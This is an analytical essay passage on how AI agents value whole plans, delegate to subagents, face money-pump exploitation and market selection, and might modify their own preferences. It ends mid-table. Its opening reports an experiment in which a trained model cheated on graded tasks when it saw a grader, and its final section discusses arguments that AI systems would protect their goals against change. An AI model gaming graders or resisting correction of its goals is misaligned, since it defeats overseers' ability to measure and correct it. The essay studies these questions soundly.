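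Varied training favors general habits over narrow ones. If 1,000 updates cover 10 kinds of task equally, a habit that helps with only one kind gets about 100 useful updates, while a habit of asking what the grader wants can benefit from all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the narrow habit gets only 10. But a habit of comparing whole plans is just as general, so varied training could also favor package values across time, provided they earn as much reward. Package values across chance are more vulnerable, because varied tasks are more likely to include gambles in which violating independence lowers the average reward.

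What a model learns may also apply only in settings that resemble training. The essay *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, in which Richard Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find. The model cheated readily on graded tasks, but it did no worse than the regular version on alignment tests that didn't involve hacking or grading. It misbehaved on those tests too when a prompt told it to expect a grade and a grader was clearly visible. A model could similarly learn to maximize average reward in tasks that look graded and keep its package values elsewhere.

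Some rewarded traits generalize beyond the tasks used in training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI added a small amount of training that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and fairness. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*, the resulting model improved on 44 of 53 independent benchmarks, including tests in fields outside that training.

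The values a model learns from training examples may depend on the documents it was trained on earlier. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter*, Chloe Li and colleagues trained one copy of a model on documents that explained its taste in cheese by pro-American values, and another on documents that explained the same taste by affordability. They then trained both copies on identical statements about which cheeses the model liked. Afterward, the first copy took pro-American positions on policy, and the second preferred accessible products in art and fashion. A developer might use the same method to explain why a model should judge plans as wholes, but the researchers have not tested whether values taught this way survive reinforcement learning.

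## Handing parts of a plan to subagents

An agent that comes out of training with package values may still delegate much of its work. Language-model agents often split a long task among subagents, AI agents that each do one part. A subagent usually sees only its own part, so its choices may not reflect the value of the whole, even if the delegating agent cares only about that value.

The delegating agent, which developers usually call an orchestrator, writes a subgoal for each part and decides how much background to pass on. When the results come back, it accepts or rejects them, or combines them into a finished product. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, point out that a single agent has access to its whole history, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages and loses some information as a result.

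Short briefings save computation because a language model rereads its history at every step. In a task of 100 equally long steps, it rereads 0 + 1 + … + 99 = 4,950 steps in total. If two subagents do 50 steps each, they reread 1,225 apiece, and passing a result from one to the other adds at most 50 more, for a total of about 2,500. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a split like this never increases the computation if a single dependency connects the two halves and the orchestrator has its location.

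An orchestrator can give the shortest briefings when it can judge each part of a plan separately. A subagent told to "make these tests pass", for example, doesn't need to know what the other subagents are doing. Delegation therefore favours values that the orchestrator can check part by part.

### Two halves that have to match

Suppose the database agent has two subagents copy records from the old database to the new one. One exports the records and the other imports them, and each has to choose file format X or Y. Judged alone, the export code scores 6 in X and 3 in Y, while the import code scores 3 in X and 6 in Y. The orchestrator values the finished job at 10 if the formats match and at 2 if they don't.

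| Export | Import | Sum of separate scores | Value of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | X | 9 | 10 |
| Y | Y | 9 | 10 |
| X | Y | 12 | 2 |
| Y | X | 6 | 2 |

If each subagent gets credit only for its own half, the export subagent picks X and the import subagent picks Y. Their scores add up to 12, the highest possible sum, but the job is worth 2. Neither subagent has made a mistake, and more capable ones would do the same. If both chose by coin toss, their choices would match half the time, and the job would be worth 6 on average.

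No other separate scores would express the orchestrator's values. If the job's value were the sum of one score for each half, the two matching jobs together would be worth as much as the two mismatched ones, because both pairs contain the same four halves. But the matching jobs are worth 20 together, and the mismatched ones are worth 4. The orchestrator could still get a match by giving each subagent a point for X and nothing for Y, but the scores would then only pass on a choice the orchestrator had already made.

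An expected-utility maximizer can hold these values, so delegation can spoil the result for such an agent too.

### Remedies and their costs

The orchestrator could show both subagents the whole table. Each would then know that the formats should match, but not which format the other will pick, because both matching jobs are worth 10. They would still need a message or a tie-breaking rule. And if every subagent reads the whole plan, delegating saves much less computation.

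Another remedy is to let the export subagent finish and then score the import subagent on the value of the whole job, which is 10 if it picks X and 2 if it picks Y. The choices then match, but the subagents can no longer work at the same time, and the export subagent still chooses without considering the whole job. If a job entirely in Y were worth 12, the export subagent would still pick X, and the import subagent would then pick X too, for a job worth 10.

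Setting the format before anyone starts is easy if the orchestrator knows that the format matters, but often it can't know. In *Passes Alone, Fails Together*, Xia, Wu and Park (2026) describe one worker who speeds up price lookups by storing recent prices, and another who adds a way to change many prices at once in the database. Each change works alone, but together they make a lookup return the old price of 100 after the price has dropped to 80. An agreed interface would have prevented this only if somebody had foreseen the stored prices before either worker wrote any code.

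A final review can catch problems that nobody foresaw. A match is worth 8 more than a mismatch, so converting one half is worthwhile if the extra work reduces the total value by less than 8, but that reduction is on top of the effort already spent on the original work. The reviewer also has to test the job as a whole, because each half passes inspection on its own.

Finally, the orchestrator could keep the separate scores and add a penalty or bonus for using one format. Suppose the export subagent prefers X by 3 and the import subagent prefers Y by 3. A penalty of more than 3 for using X makes both choose Y, and a bonus of more than 3 makes both choose X. With a penalty or bonus of less than 3, they still choose different formats. Language models respond to such incentives. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, a 2026 paper on groups of models that can share information without losing anything,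 found that several capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Small rewards for sharing improved their groups' results.

### What prices can carry

In the format example, the orchestrator has to choose a combination before it sets the price. Prices would be more useful if they let the subagents find the best combination themselves, but they can do this only for some package values.

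Suppose two subagents compete for two time slots on a computer. The first produces 10 if it gets both slots and nothing if it gets only one. The second produces 6 with either slot and has no use for another. The best allocation gives both slots to the first subagent, but no per-slot prices can achieve this. Each slot must cost at least 6 to keep the second subagent from buying one, so the pair would cost at least 12, more than the 10 it is worth to the first. The orchestrator could instead charge 7 for one slot and 8 for the pair, but these prices themselves violate the package principle.

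Suitable prices always exist if every buyer treats the items as gross substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one item never reduces the buyer's demand for another. The economists Faruk Gul and Ennio Stacchetti prove in *Walrasian equilibrium with gross substitutes* that this guarantee fails for any larger class of preferences that includes those of buyers who want only one item. Some classes with complements have the guarantee too. Sun and Yang (2006) prove in *Equilibria and Indivisibilities* that suitable prices exist if the items fall into two groups, and every buyer treats items in the same group as substitutes and items in different groups as complements. Subagents that each need a processor and a dataset might satisfy this condition, but the time slots don't, because one subagent treats them as complements and the other as substitutes.

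These results are about dividing scarce items. Formats aren't scarce, and the value of one subagent's choice depends on what the other chooses. A price can therefore make the subagents choose matching formats, but their responses to it don't show that matching is worthwhile.

A price can also convey some package values that depend on more than one chance outcome. Consider the agent that starts with an 11% chance of B and plans to refuse A if the event occurs. Suppose it leaves that choice to a subagent with the same utilities and dislike of disappointment, but tells the subagent only what is on offer then. The subagent prefers A, so it swaps B for A, and the original agent gets the plan it had rejected. The short briefing has the same effect as decision-tree separability, because the subagent can't take the ruled-out branch into account.

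The agent only has to give the subagent the one number that let it plan backward, not the whole decision tree. It can pass this number on as a charge of 0.06 for ending up with nothing. A subagent that includes this charge when it averages the scores keeps B. A rank-dependent agent generally has no such number to pass on.

### Best for each part or best for the whole

Researchers in reinforcement learning met this problem long before language models. Thomas Dietterich, in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, introduced a method in which a programmer divides a task into a hierarchy of subtasks and an agent learns a policy for each. The value of doing subtask *a* as part of a larger task *i*, starting from state *s*, is

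Q(*i*, *s*, *a*) = V(*a*, *s*) + C(*i*, *s*, *a*)

where V is the reward the agent expects during the subtask and C is what it expects from the rest of the larger task afterwards. In one of Dietterich's examples, a taxi spends 2 fetching a passenger. The delivery then costs 8 and earns 20, so C is 12 and the whole trip is worth −2 + 12 = 10.

The two terms always add up to the value of the larger task, but the subtasks aren't independent, because C depends on how the subtask ends. An agent that learns the subtask by itself accounts only for V. Dietterich therefore distinguishes two standards. A policy is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns more total reward. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given the policies of the smaller subtasks it uses. MAXQ is designed to achieve only recursive optimality.

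Dietterich illustrates the gap with a robot that has to leave a room by one of two doors and reach a goal in the next room in as few moves as possible. The goal is 2 moves from the upper door and 6 from the lower one. The robot starts 4 moves from the upper door and 2 from the lower. If its subtask is just to leave the room in as few moves as possible, it takes the lower door and needs 2 + 6 = 8 moves to reach the goal, when the upper door would have taken 4 + 2 = 6.

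The programmer can fix this by adding a reward of −2 for ending at the upper door and −6 for ending at the lower one. These rewards assign a value to finishing at each door, and the programmer has to guess those values. Dietterich reports that an earlier method could learn them automatically, but it had to solve the whole set of subtasks repeatedly and wasn't always faster than solving the original problem in one piece.

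Dietterich accepted the weaker standard because an agent can learn a context-free subtask once, reuse it elsewhere, and ignore everything irrelevant to it. With these simplifications, MAXQ learned much faster in experiments than an ordinary algorithm that treated the task as a whole. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) notes that MAXQ can still reach the stronger standard where it matters if the designer gives the subtask the relevant facts, such as the robot's destination. MAXQ's stored values also let an agent reconsider at every step instead of waiting for a subtask to finish, which can improve the result but requires extra learning.

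### When stored values have to agree

An orchestrator that delegates often may store estimates of what different parts of a plan are worth. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a 2024 post by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, examines when stored values have to be consistent with one another. In its main example, a player has a whole number from 0 to 99 and ten turns to change it, and only the final number earns points. The stored values have to satisfy Bellman's equation. If the player can turn 23 into 23, 25, 22 or 70, the value of holding 23 at turn 5 must equal the highest value among those four numbers at turn 6.

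These equations depend on which moves are possible, not on how many points each number earns, so one can find an inconsistency without knowing the player's goal.

Applying the test to the format example shows why separate scores fail. If the export code is in X, the job is worth 10 with the import in X and 2 with the import in Y. If the export code is in Y, these values are reversed. An orchestrator that stores a single value for "import in Y" must therefore be wrong in at least one case. Storing a value for each combination corrects the error, so making the stored values consistent protects the package value.

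The test doesn't apply to every kind of goal. Wentworth acknowledges that an agent may care about whole trajectories or about each step, and a commenter shows that some set of step-by-step rewards would justify any given set of stored values. If the orchestrator cared about the quality of each half for its own sake, the scores of 6 and 3 would be part of its goal. The post also doesn't cover chance, so it gives no argument against valuing a gamble's possible outcomes as a package.

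### Experiments with teams of language models

Recent experiments suggest that splitting work helps when the parts are nearly independent and hurts when they aren't. Kim and colleagues compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, giving each the same total computing budget. On financial analysis, where subagents could search different sources in parallel, an orchestrator with subagents raised the average score from 0.349 to 0.631. On PlanCraft, a Minecraft crafting benchmark, the same arrangement lowered the score from 0.568 to 0.282. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The orchestrator assigned one subagent to the recipe, another to the inventory and a third to the crafting, although only the third had anything useful to do. Some of this loss may be due to the shared budget, which left each team member fewer steps,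 rather than to neglect of the whole task.

Yuan and colleagues found a similar pattern with a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna. A single agent solved 77% of a set of command-line tasks, while three general-purpose team designs solved 69% to 73%. On everyday assistant tasks, the teams scored 63 to 67 and the single agent scored 62. The researchers' own method, which creates a subagent only where it predicts that a single dependency connects two parts of the task, solved 75% of the command-line tasks and scored 74 on the assistant tasks. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared a single customer service agent with a team made up of an orchestrator, a database agent and a policy adviser, over about 7,950 simulated conversations. Yang and Shi recommend the single agent over that team as the default.

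The closest counterpart to the format example is in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 155 pairs of programming requests that affect the same code. In some pairs, the obvious solutions clash, although one program can satisfy both requests. In the others, the two pieces of code need a common interface. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs, and six combinations of open-weight models and agent software on all 155. The table gives the share of pairs in which the final code satisfied both requests.

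| Set-up | Opus 4.8, clashing | Opus 4.8, interface | Open-weight, clashing | Open-weight, interface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 60% | 72% |
| Orchestrator with two subagents | 58% | 77% | 46% | 59% |
| Two agents in sequence | 54% | 77% | 60% | 71% |
| Two agents at once, each shown both requests and able to send messages | 56% | 83% | 48% | 71% |
| Two agents at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 19% | 53% |

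In 58% of the cases where agents working at the same time failed on clashing requests, each half passed its own tests but no combination of the two passed both sets. Even with access to the tests for their own halves, pairs of unaware Opus agents succeeded on only 38% of clashing requests, while a single agent with all the tests succeeded on 98%.

Letting one agent start from the other's finished code recovered most of the loss, at about the same computing cost as having them work separately. Showing both Opus agents both requests worked about as well on clashing requests, but cost 2.7 times as much as using a single agent. Having a model repair clashes afterward raised the success rate of unaware Opus agents only from 14% to 16%. When both agents knew both requests, they succeeded 61% of the time if they had agreed who was responsible for the disputed code and 29% otherwise.

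The orchestrator is the fairest test of delegation, since it knows both requests and only the subagents have a partial view. With Opus 4.8, it did worse than a single agent on about two of the 50 clashing pairs and three of the 35 interface pairs, which could easily be chance. The open-weight orchestrators averaged 13 or 14 percentage points below a single agent, but they also used only 55% to 66% as much computation.

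Mediratta and colleagues chose tasks that require coordination, so their results don't show how often such clashes occur in practice. Xia and colleagues found clashes in 97% of runs on tasks built to produce them, and a message describing the other change fixed 82% of runs. But they found only one clash in 834 runs on pairs of real changes to Django, a widely used web framework. Human reviewers had already checked those changes and may have removed the incompatibilities.

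Larger teams may have more trouble. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that success on 46 programming tasks fell from 69% with two agents to 30% with four. In its two-agent tests, messages helped agents avoid editing the same lines but didn't make them more likely to succeed, partly because the agents hadn't agreed on what the code should do. The study used 2025 models, and the agents worked as equals without an orchestrator. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) found that an orchestrator with small specialized subagents can outperform a much larger single model on tasks that rely heavily on tools. The team's performance depended mainly on the orchestrator's ability, not the subagents'.

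### Whether the orchestrator's preferences change

All these experiments measure the quality of the finished work, not the orchestrator's preferences. Delegation alone gives little reason to think those preferences have changed. In MAXQ, the end rewards guide the learning of subtasks but don't count toward the value of the overall policy. An orchestrator can likewise score the export code at 6 and the import code at 3 and still value the whole job at 10.

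One could check this by showing the orchestrator two finished jobs, one with matching halves that score 6 and 3 and one with mismatched halves that both score 6. If it picks the matching job, it still values the package, and the mistake was in how it evaluated the parts. If it picks the mismatched job, either it has adopted the separate scores as its own or it never valued the package.

An orchestrator might adopt the scores if a developer trained it to maximize their sum, since a mismatch would earn 12 and a match would earn 9. The change would then come from the training and affect only the agent's utility function.

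A system can also behave as if its preferences had changed even though no agent in it has changed. If an orchestrator accepts each part that passes that part's tests and never checks the finished job, the system chooses like an agent that adds up separate scores. Those choices matter more to someone who relies on the system than what the orchestrator would prefer if it saw the whole.

Delegation can make an agent with package values across chance exploitable without bringing it closer to maximizing expected utility. If the resolute agent in the running example has to leave the later choice to a subagent with a short briefing, it can foresee the swap and does better to pay the trader a small fee to prevent it. It then makes the same choice as the sophisticated agent, although its preferences haven't changed.

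## Competition and exploitation by others

Each fee an agent pays to a trader makes the agent slightly poorer and the trader slightly richer. If this happens often enough, agents that pay such fees will lose money, customers or funding to agents that don't, until almost no agents still in use can be money-pumped. This selection argument doesn't require any agent to notice a fault in its own preferences, since a rival can replace it.

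Bales puts the argument in terms of optimization power, the work and resources that go into making a system capable. It comes from engineers, from AI systems that help train other systems, and from competition, since people keep the most capable systems and drop the rest. If being exploitable makes a system less capable, optimization power should make exploitable systems rarer. Bales agrees that it would have some effect but doubts that it would eliminate them.

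### What an exploiter needs

The exploiter has to know the agent's preferences well enough to choose the right offers, and be able to make those offers. For instance, an agent with exploitable preferences about a rare mineral is safe from anyone who has none of the mineral. The exploiter also has to gain more than the offers cost. The agent must either fail to see the whole sequence of offers or, like the sophisticated agent, see it but be unable to stick to a plan.

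AI agents may be easier to exploit than people in one respect. A trader with access to an agent's code or a copy of the model can test offers in private until some work. If a million copies of the model are in use, the same offers may work on all of them.

It is less obvious that the trader would gain. In the running example, the trader charges a fee to protect the agent from a later offer of A, a sure $1 million, in exchange for B, a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The threat is credible only if the trader is willing to make that swap, which would give the trader a gamble worth about $4.5 million on average for $1 million. A trader who cares only about average profit would expect to make 0.11 × $3.5 million, or about $390,000, by waiting for the 11% event and offering the swap. The fee is at most 0.0023 in utility, or about $2,300 if the agent's utility rises roughly evenly with money up to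 $1 million, so this trader would much rather the agent declined the protection.

Such a trader profits from the agent's caution, not from its violation of independence. An expected-utility maximizer that assigned $5 million a utility of 1.05 instead of 1.15 would also give up B for A, and the trader would profit just as much.

An agent might also run into a damaging sequence by accident. Bales notes that this is a reason to guard against the sequences that ordinary events are likely to produce, but not against every possible one.

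### Other ways to lose money

According to Bales, being immune to exploitation that never happens has no benefit, and an agent that satisfies all the axioms can still be exploited in the everyday sense. Employers can use economic power, fraudsters can supply false information, and investors can trade on what they know and others don't. Someone determined to take advantage of an agent with coherent preferences can use these methods instead.

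Experiments with AI agents in markets mostly show losses of this everyday kind. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over cars, electronics and real estate, with the buyer given a budget and the seller told the wholesale cost. As a seller, GPT-4.1 made 13.3 times the total profit of GPT-3.5, the weakest model. Some buyers exceeded their budgets or paid more than the retail price, and some sellers sold below cost. Buyers with generous budgets also gave in sooner, although they were told to get the lowest price. Zhu and colleagues attribute such losses to gaps in capability, including poor numerical reasoning and failures to follow instructions, and their explanation does not involve cyclic preferences.

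Those models are now old, and more recent agents seem to bargain better. In the supply-chain negotiations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the largest possible joint gain, but they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark.

Other weaknesses have less to do with bargaining skill than with bias. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) links exploitative outcomes in bargaining games to cognitive biases that persist in frontier models. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), every model favoured the first proposal it received. Responding quickly gave a seller 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. A seller can exploit this bias without knowing how the agent values packages.

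A simple pump might rarely work on language models. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that models' choices among risky options rarely formed cycles, but were affected more by economically irrelevant features of a menu. An exploiter might therefore gain more by rearranging the menu than by designing a pump. The absence of cycles doesn't rule out package values across chance, since the agent in the running example has such values but no cycles. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) reports that current models resist obvious attempts to exploit contracts, and calls for more study of attackers who adapt to the agent.

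### What protection costs

Protecting an agent from exploitation by making it satisfy the axioms takes effort that could have gone into something else, such as teaching it to reason about financial markets, which might save it more money. Bales adds that this protection takes extra computation, and that a more coherent successor might spend resources on things the original agent didn't want.

Human groups such as company boards can have cyclic preferences even when each member's preferences are transitive. On a board of three, Alice and Bob might prefer plan X to Y, Bob and Carol might prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice might prefer Z to X, so each plan would lose a majority vote to another. Companies face fierce competition, yet many boards decide by majority vote. Bales infers that the danger of exploitation is small in practice, that the benefits of majority voting outweigh it, or both.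 Democracies are similar, because successive governments can reverse one another's choices.

One weakness of the comparison is that boards can limit how often members reopen a settled question, which protects them much as keeping to a plan would. The survival of majority voting may therefore show only that a simple safeguard is enough. Either way, competition has not forced boards to adopt transitive preferences. Bales presents the comparison as only suggestive, but it fits the weaker prediction that agents face pressure toward expected-utility maximization mainly where exploitation is likely.

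The strength of that pressure depends on how often the agent encounters money pumps. In the running example, the sophisticated agent loses at most about $2,300 per encounter. Suppose the agent will make 10,000 decisions before its developer replaces it, and retraining it to satisfy independence would cost $100,000. Retraining would then pay for itself after 44 encounters, or about one in every 230 decisions. If the agent could instead store a plan and check it for 10 cents a decision, the total cost would be $1,000, which would pay for itself if one decision in 23,000 involved a pump. Keeping only a record of past trades might cost even less, but it would only prevent the exploitation, not secure the plan the agent wanted.

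| Prizes | Most the agent can lose per encounter | Retraining pays if pumps are more common than | Storing plans pays if pumps are more common than |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million and $5 million | $2,300 | 1 decision in 230 | 1 decision in 23,000 |
| $1,000 and $5,000 | $2.30 | Never pays | 1 decision in 23 |

In the second row, the utilities follow the same pattern at a thousandth of the scale. Even if every decision involved a money pump, the agent would lose only $23,000, which is less than the cost of retraining it.

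A myopic agent can lose more, because a trader can charge it once before the 11% event and again afterwards. The trader can take up to 0.0023 plus 11% of 0.042, or about 0.0069 on average. Either remedy would be worthwhile for this agent at about a third of the frequency.

Retraining also harms the agent's owner if the owner shares its dislike of disappointment. The retrained agent will choose B whenever someone offers it a direct choice between A and B, and the owner values B at 0.042 less than A. That loss is about 18 times the highest fee, so even if retraining were free, it would do more harm than good unless pumps were at least 18 times as common as such choices.

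A resolute agent pays no fee. Such traders therefore put pressure on agents to keep to their plans, but not on a resolute agent to give up its package values.

### Rival traders

These figures assume a single trader who can charge whatever the agent will pay. The economist David Laibson works through an example with and without competition. In Laibson (2018), in *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium*, an agent lives for three days and starts with 3, 2 and 1 units of consumption. On the first day it values a plan at

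ln *c*₁ + ½(ln *c*₂ + ln *c*₃)

so it would like equal amounts on days 2 and 3. On day 2 it will count day 3 at only half the weight of day 2, but it doesn't foresee this change.

An agent starts with 3, 2 and 1 units for days 1, 2 and 3. A monopolist offers it 2.91, 1.46 and 1.46 instead, and it accepts. On day 2 the monopolist offers 1.84 and 0.92 for the two remaining days, and the agent accepts again. It ends up with less on every day than it started with, and the monopolist keeps about a third of a unit. If several traders compete, however, the first trade gives the agent 3, 1.5 and 1.5, and the second returns it to 3, 2 and 1, so it loses nothing.

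Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, prove that in competitive equilibrium no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what it started with, whatever it believes about its own future behaviour. An earlier version of the paper (Yariv and Laibson, 2004) adds that if trading is costly, only agents with mistaken beliefs about what they will do later can suffer such losses.

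The theorem requires time-separable preferences, meaning that the values of different days add up, so it doesn't cover package values across time. It also doesn't cover agents that change their minds after a chance event. But the reasoning behind it seems to apply to the running example. If one trader charges $2,300 to lock in B, another can offer the same service for $2,000, and competition should push the fee down toward the cost of providing it.

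An agent can lose nothing to traders and still do badly by its own standards. In another of Laibson's examples, an agent that correctly foresees its behaviour starts with 2.5, 2 and 1.5 units for three days, and in a competitive market it ends up with 3, 2 and 1. It is worse off by the preferences it holds on each day, but it still has six units in total. Selection that works through wealth can't remove such an agent, because it is no poorer than before.

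Competition gives less protection against hidden fees. Suppose a bank account costs $100 to provide, and half of all customers run up $60 in fees they didn't expect. The other half avoid the fees through effort equivalent to $10. Competing banks will charge $70 for the account, so careless customers pay $130, while careful ones pay $70 plus the effort, for a total equivalent to $80. A rival could advertise a $100 account with no hidden fees, but any customer who learned about the fees from the advertisement would do better to stay at the old bank and avoid them. Laibson calls this the curse of education. It suggests that other traders may have little reason to point out a weakness in an AI agent's preferences, even if they don't exploit it themselves.

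### Who survives in a market

Economists have also studied whether markets eventually drive out investors with mistaken beliefs. An investor survives if its share of the economy doesn't shrink to zero. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that survival depends only on patience and beliefs when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event. The result applies to agents with separable expected-utility preferences in an economy whose total resources stay within fixed bounds.

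Suppose two equally patient agents with logarithmic utility bet against each other on a fair coin. One believes that the chance of heads is 50%, and the other believes it is 55%. Competition selects against the mistaken agent, but slowly, because its wealth relative to its rival's typically shrinks by only about 0.5% a round and takes about 138 rounds to halve. If the mistaken agent is instead more patient, with a discount factor of 0.96 a round to its rival's 0.95, it saves more, which adds about 1% a round to its relative wealth. This outweighs the loss from its mistake, so it eventually owns almost all the wealth.

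All the agents in this model already maximize expected utility, so the model can't show that such agents outlast others. Blume and Easley also find that selection for accurate beliefs can fail when markets are incomplete.

In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) drops the assumption that preferences are separable over time. Recursive preferences combine today's consumption with a single number that summarizes the agent's prospects from tomorrow on. An agent with such preferences can care about when it learns a gamble's outcome, even if the timing doesn't change what it consumes, so it may not maximize expected utility over consumption histories. The model has complete markets and two types of agent with identical preferences but different beliefs about economic growth.

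Which agents survive depends on risk aversion, γ, and on ρ, which is high when an agent is reluctant to shift consumption from one date to another. Under separable preferences, γ and ρ are equal, and the agent with more accurate beliefs eventually dominates. QuantEcon's online lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* shows that both agents can survive only if γ is greater than ρ. Its formulas imply that, with γ = 5, ρ = ⅔ and annual volatility of 2%, an agent that overestimates growth by 0.2 percentage points a year eventually dominates a rival with accurate beliefs. If it overestimates growth by 0.5 points, both survive indefinitely. Optimists hold more of the risky asset, which pays more on average, and with these values they also save more because they expect higher returns.

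Because both agents have the same preferences, this isn't a contest between recursive preferences and expected utility. In *Survival with Ambiguity* (Guerdjikova and Sciubba, 2012), investors who maximize expected utility compete with ambiguity-averse investors, who dislike not knowing the probabilities they face. Ambiguity aversion can lead an investor to value its payoffs across possible outcomes as a package, because what it would pay for a gain in one outcome can depend on what it would receive in the others. Both groups are equally patient and have correct beliefs.

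If investors can learn the true probabilities over time, or if the economy's total resources are certain, the ambiguity-averse investors survive but have no lasting effect on prices. Otherwise, they tend to vanish if their aversion stays the same in absolute terms as their wealth changes. If it grows as they become poorer, they save more, and they survive with positive probability and influence prices. Guerdjikova and Sciubba also report Scott Condie's earlier finding that investors who always assume the worst probabilities disappear unless total resources are certain.

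Markets can therefore select against some package values across chance. In these models, they do so through saving and investment, without any investor having to be money-pumped. None of the models covers the disappointment-averse agent in the running example, so predicting how it would fare would need a separate analysis.

### Selection by developers and customers

Few AI agents depend on their own wealth to keep operating. They stay in use because developers keep training them and customers keep paying for them, and both groups may care about things other than how much money the agents make.

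Some people expect developers to favour agents that care only about outcomes, not how they achieve them, because such agents are easier to train and more competitive. They are easier to train because feedback on results takes less time and effort to get than feedback on conduct. A trading firm, for example, knows every evening how much profit its agent made, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. Agents without scruples are more competitive because they can use methods that other agents would rule out.

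A constrained agent may cost only modestly more to develop, however. A developer could train one agent purely for profit, then train a second to copy the first but make no trade when the first would break the law. This takes two training runs instead of one, and it assumes that the profit-seeking agent is safe to build, which becomes doubtful as systems grow more capable.

Buyers have reasons to want constrained agents. A company that hires a bookkeeper doesn't want one who commits fraud whenever the expected benefits seem to outweigh the harms, partly because the bookkeeper might miscalculate. The same company will want an AI agent that can't gamble away its money, and AI developers that hope to stay in business need to protect their reputations. These motives would weaken if developers came to believe they were in a race and would lose if they delayed.

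A rule against illegal trades, or a preference for finishing a job in the right order, can be part of a utility function over whole histories. Demand for constrained agents therefore helps to preserve package values across time. Whether competition also preserves package values across chance depends largely on how buyers compare agents. A developer that ranks agents by their average score over thousands of tasks will tend to keep those that choose B over A. A customer with one large job, who would hate to end up with nothing, may prefer an agent that chooses A.

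Customers can only select against a weakness they notice. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for 69 employees. Some versions of the market randomly assigned each participant an agent running on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Participants still rated the deals as about equally fair, at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku.

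Anthropic could detect the difference because it ran several versions of the market and compared prices. Developers may therefore be better able than customers to select against such weaknesses. The fee in the running example would be harder for customers to notice, because it is small and arises only when a particular kind of trader appears.

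## Whether the agent would change its own preferences

An AI agent might notice a small fee that it pays, even if its customers never do. If it can edit its own code or help train the model that replaces it, it could change the preferences that lead it to pay. Whether it would want to depends on what it would gain, judged by its current values.

### What the agents in the example would pay for

The sophisticated agent starts with an 11% chance of B, the gamble on $5 million. It wants to keep B if the 11% event occurs, but it foresees swapping B for A, the sure $1 million. A device that held the agent to B would raise the value of its position from 0.0582 to 0.0605, so the agent would pay up to 0.0023 for one. If the trader charges less than that to lock in B, the agent would pay no more than the trader's fee for the device, because both secure the same plan.

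The resolute agent wouldn't pay for the device, since it keeps B anyway, and neither would the myopic agent, since it doesn't foresee the swap.

The sophisticated agent could instead turn itself into an expected-utility maximizer that values $5 million at 1.15. This would defeat the trader, because it would then value B at 1.045 and keep it. But it would also take B in a direct choice between A and B, where the original agent prefers A by 0.042.

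| Change | Choice after the 11% event | Direct choice between A and B |
|---|---|---|
| None | A | A |
| A device for this one plan | B | A |
| A general habit of keeping to the best plan | B | A |
| Expected utility, with $5 million worth 1.15 | B | B |
| Expected utility, with $5 million worth 1.05 | A | A |

At the start, the agent wants to choose B after the event but A in the direct choice. No utility function over sums of money produces that combination. The agent needs a way to commit itself, and becoming an expected-utility maximizer is a poor substitute unless it expects to meet mostly traders.

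The device is worth 0.0023 to the agent before the event, but afterward the agent would give up as much as 0.042 to be rid of it. An agent that discovers only after the event that it can edit its own code therefore has no reason to bind itself to B.

### A more orderly successor

An agent with cyclic preferences may have a reason not to make them transitive, even though it might seem to have more to gain from doing so. Bales considers such an agent that can shape the training of its successor. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of the agent's preferences, so it may spend resources on things the agent considers worse.

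The job candidate from the first section has cyclic preferences, which include preferring the assistant professorship to the full one. Suppose the candidate appoints a representative who ranks the full professorship first and the assistant one last. The representative would pay the dean $20 to exchange an assistant professorship for a full one. The candidate values the opposite switch at $30, so this exchange leaves them $50 worse off by their own reckoning. If the dean offers the whole cycle, the representative saves the candidate $60, but a candidate who can plan ahead and keep to the plan saves the same amount without a representative.

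The argument assumes that the agent cares which outcomes occur, regardless of who causes them. A candidate who cared only about contracts they signed personally wouldn't mind what the representative did. Bales also doubts that AI systems would modify themselves to avoid exploitation.

### Judging a change by present values

The agent in this example judges its successor by its own current preferences. Omohundro predicted that AI systems would come to represent their goals as utility functions. He also argued that they would protect those goals, because a goal is more likely to be achieved if the agent's future versions pursue it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out when agents would protect their goals.

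In their model, each action may also replace the agent's policy or utility function. They compare three kinds of agent that differ in how they value the future.

| Agent | Utility function it applies to the future | Does it foresee how a change will affect its actions? | Attitude to changing itself |
|---|---|---|---|
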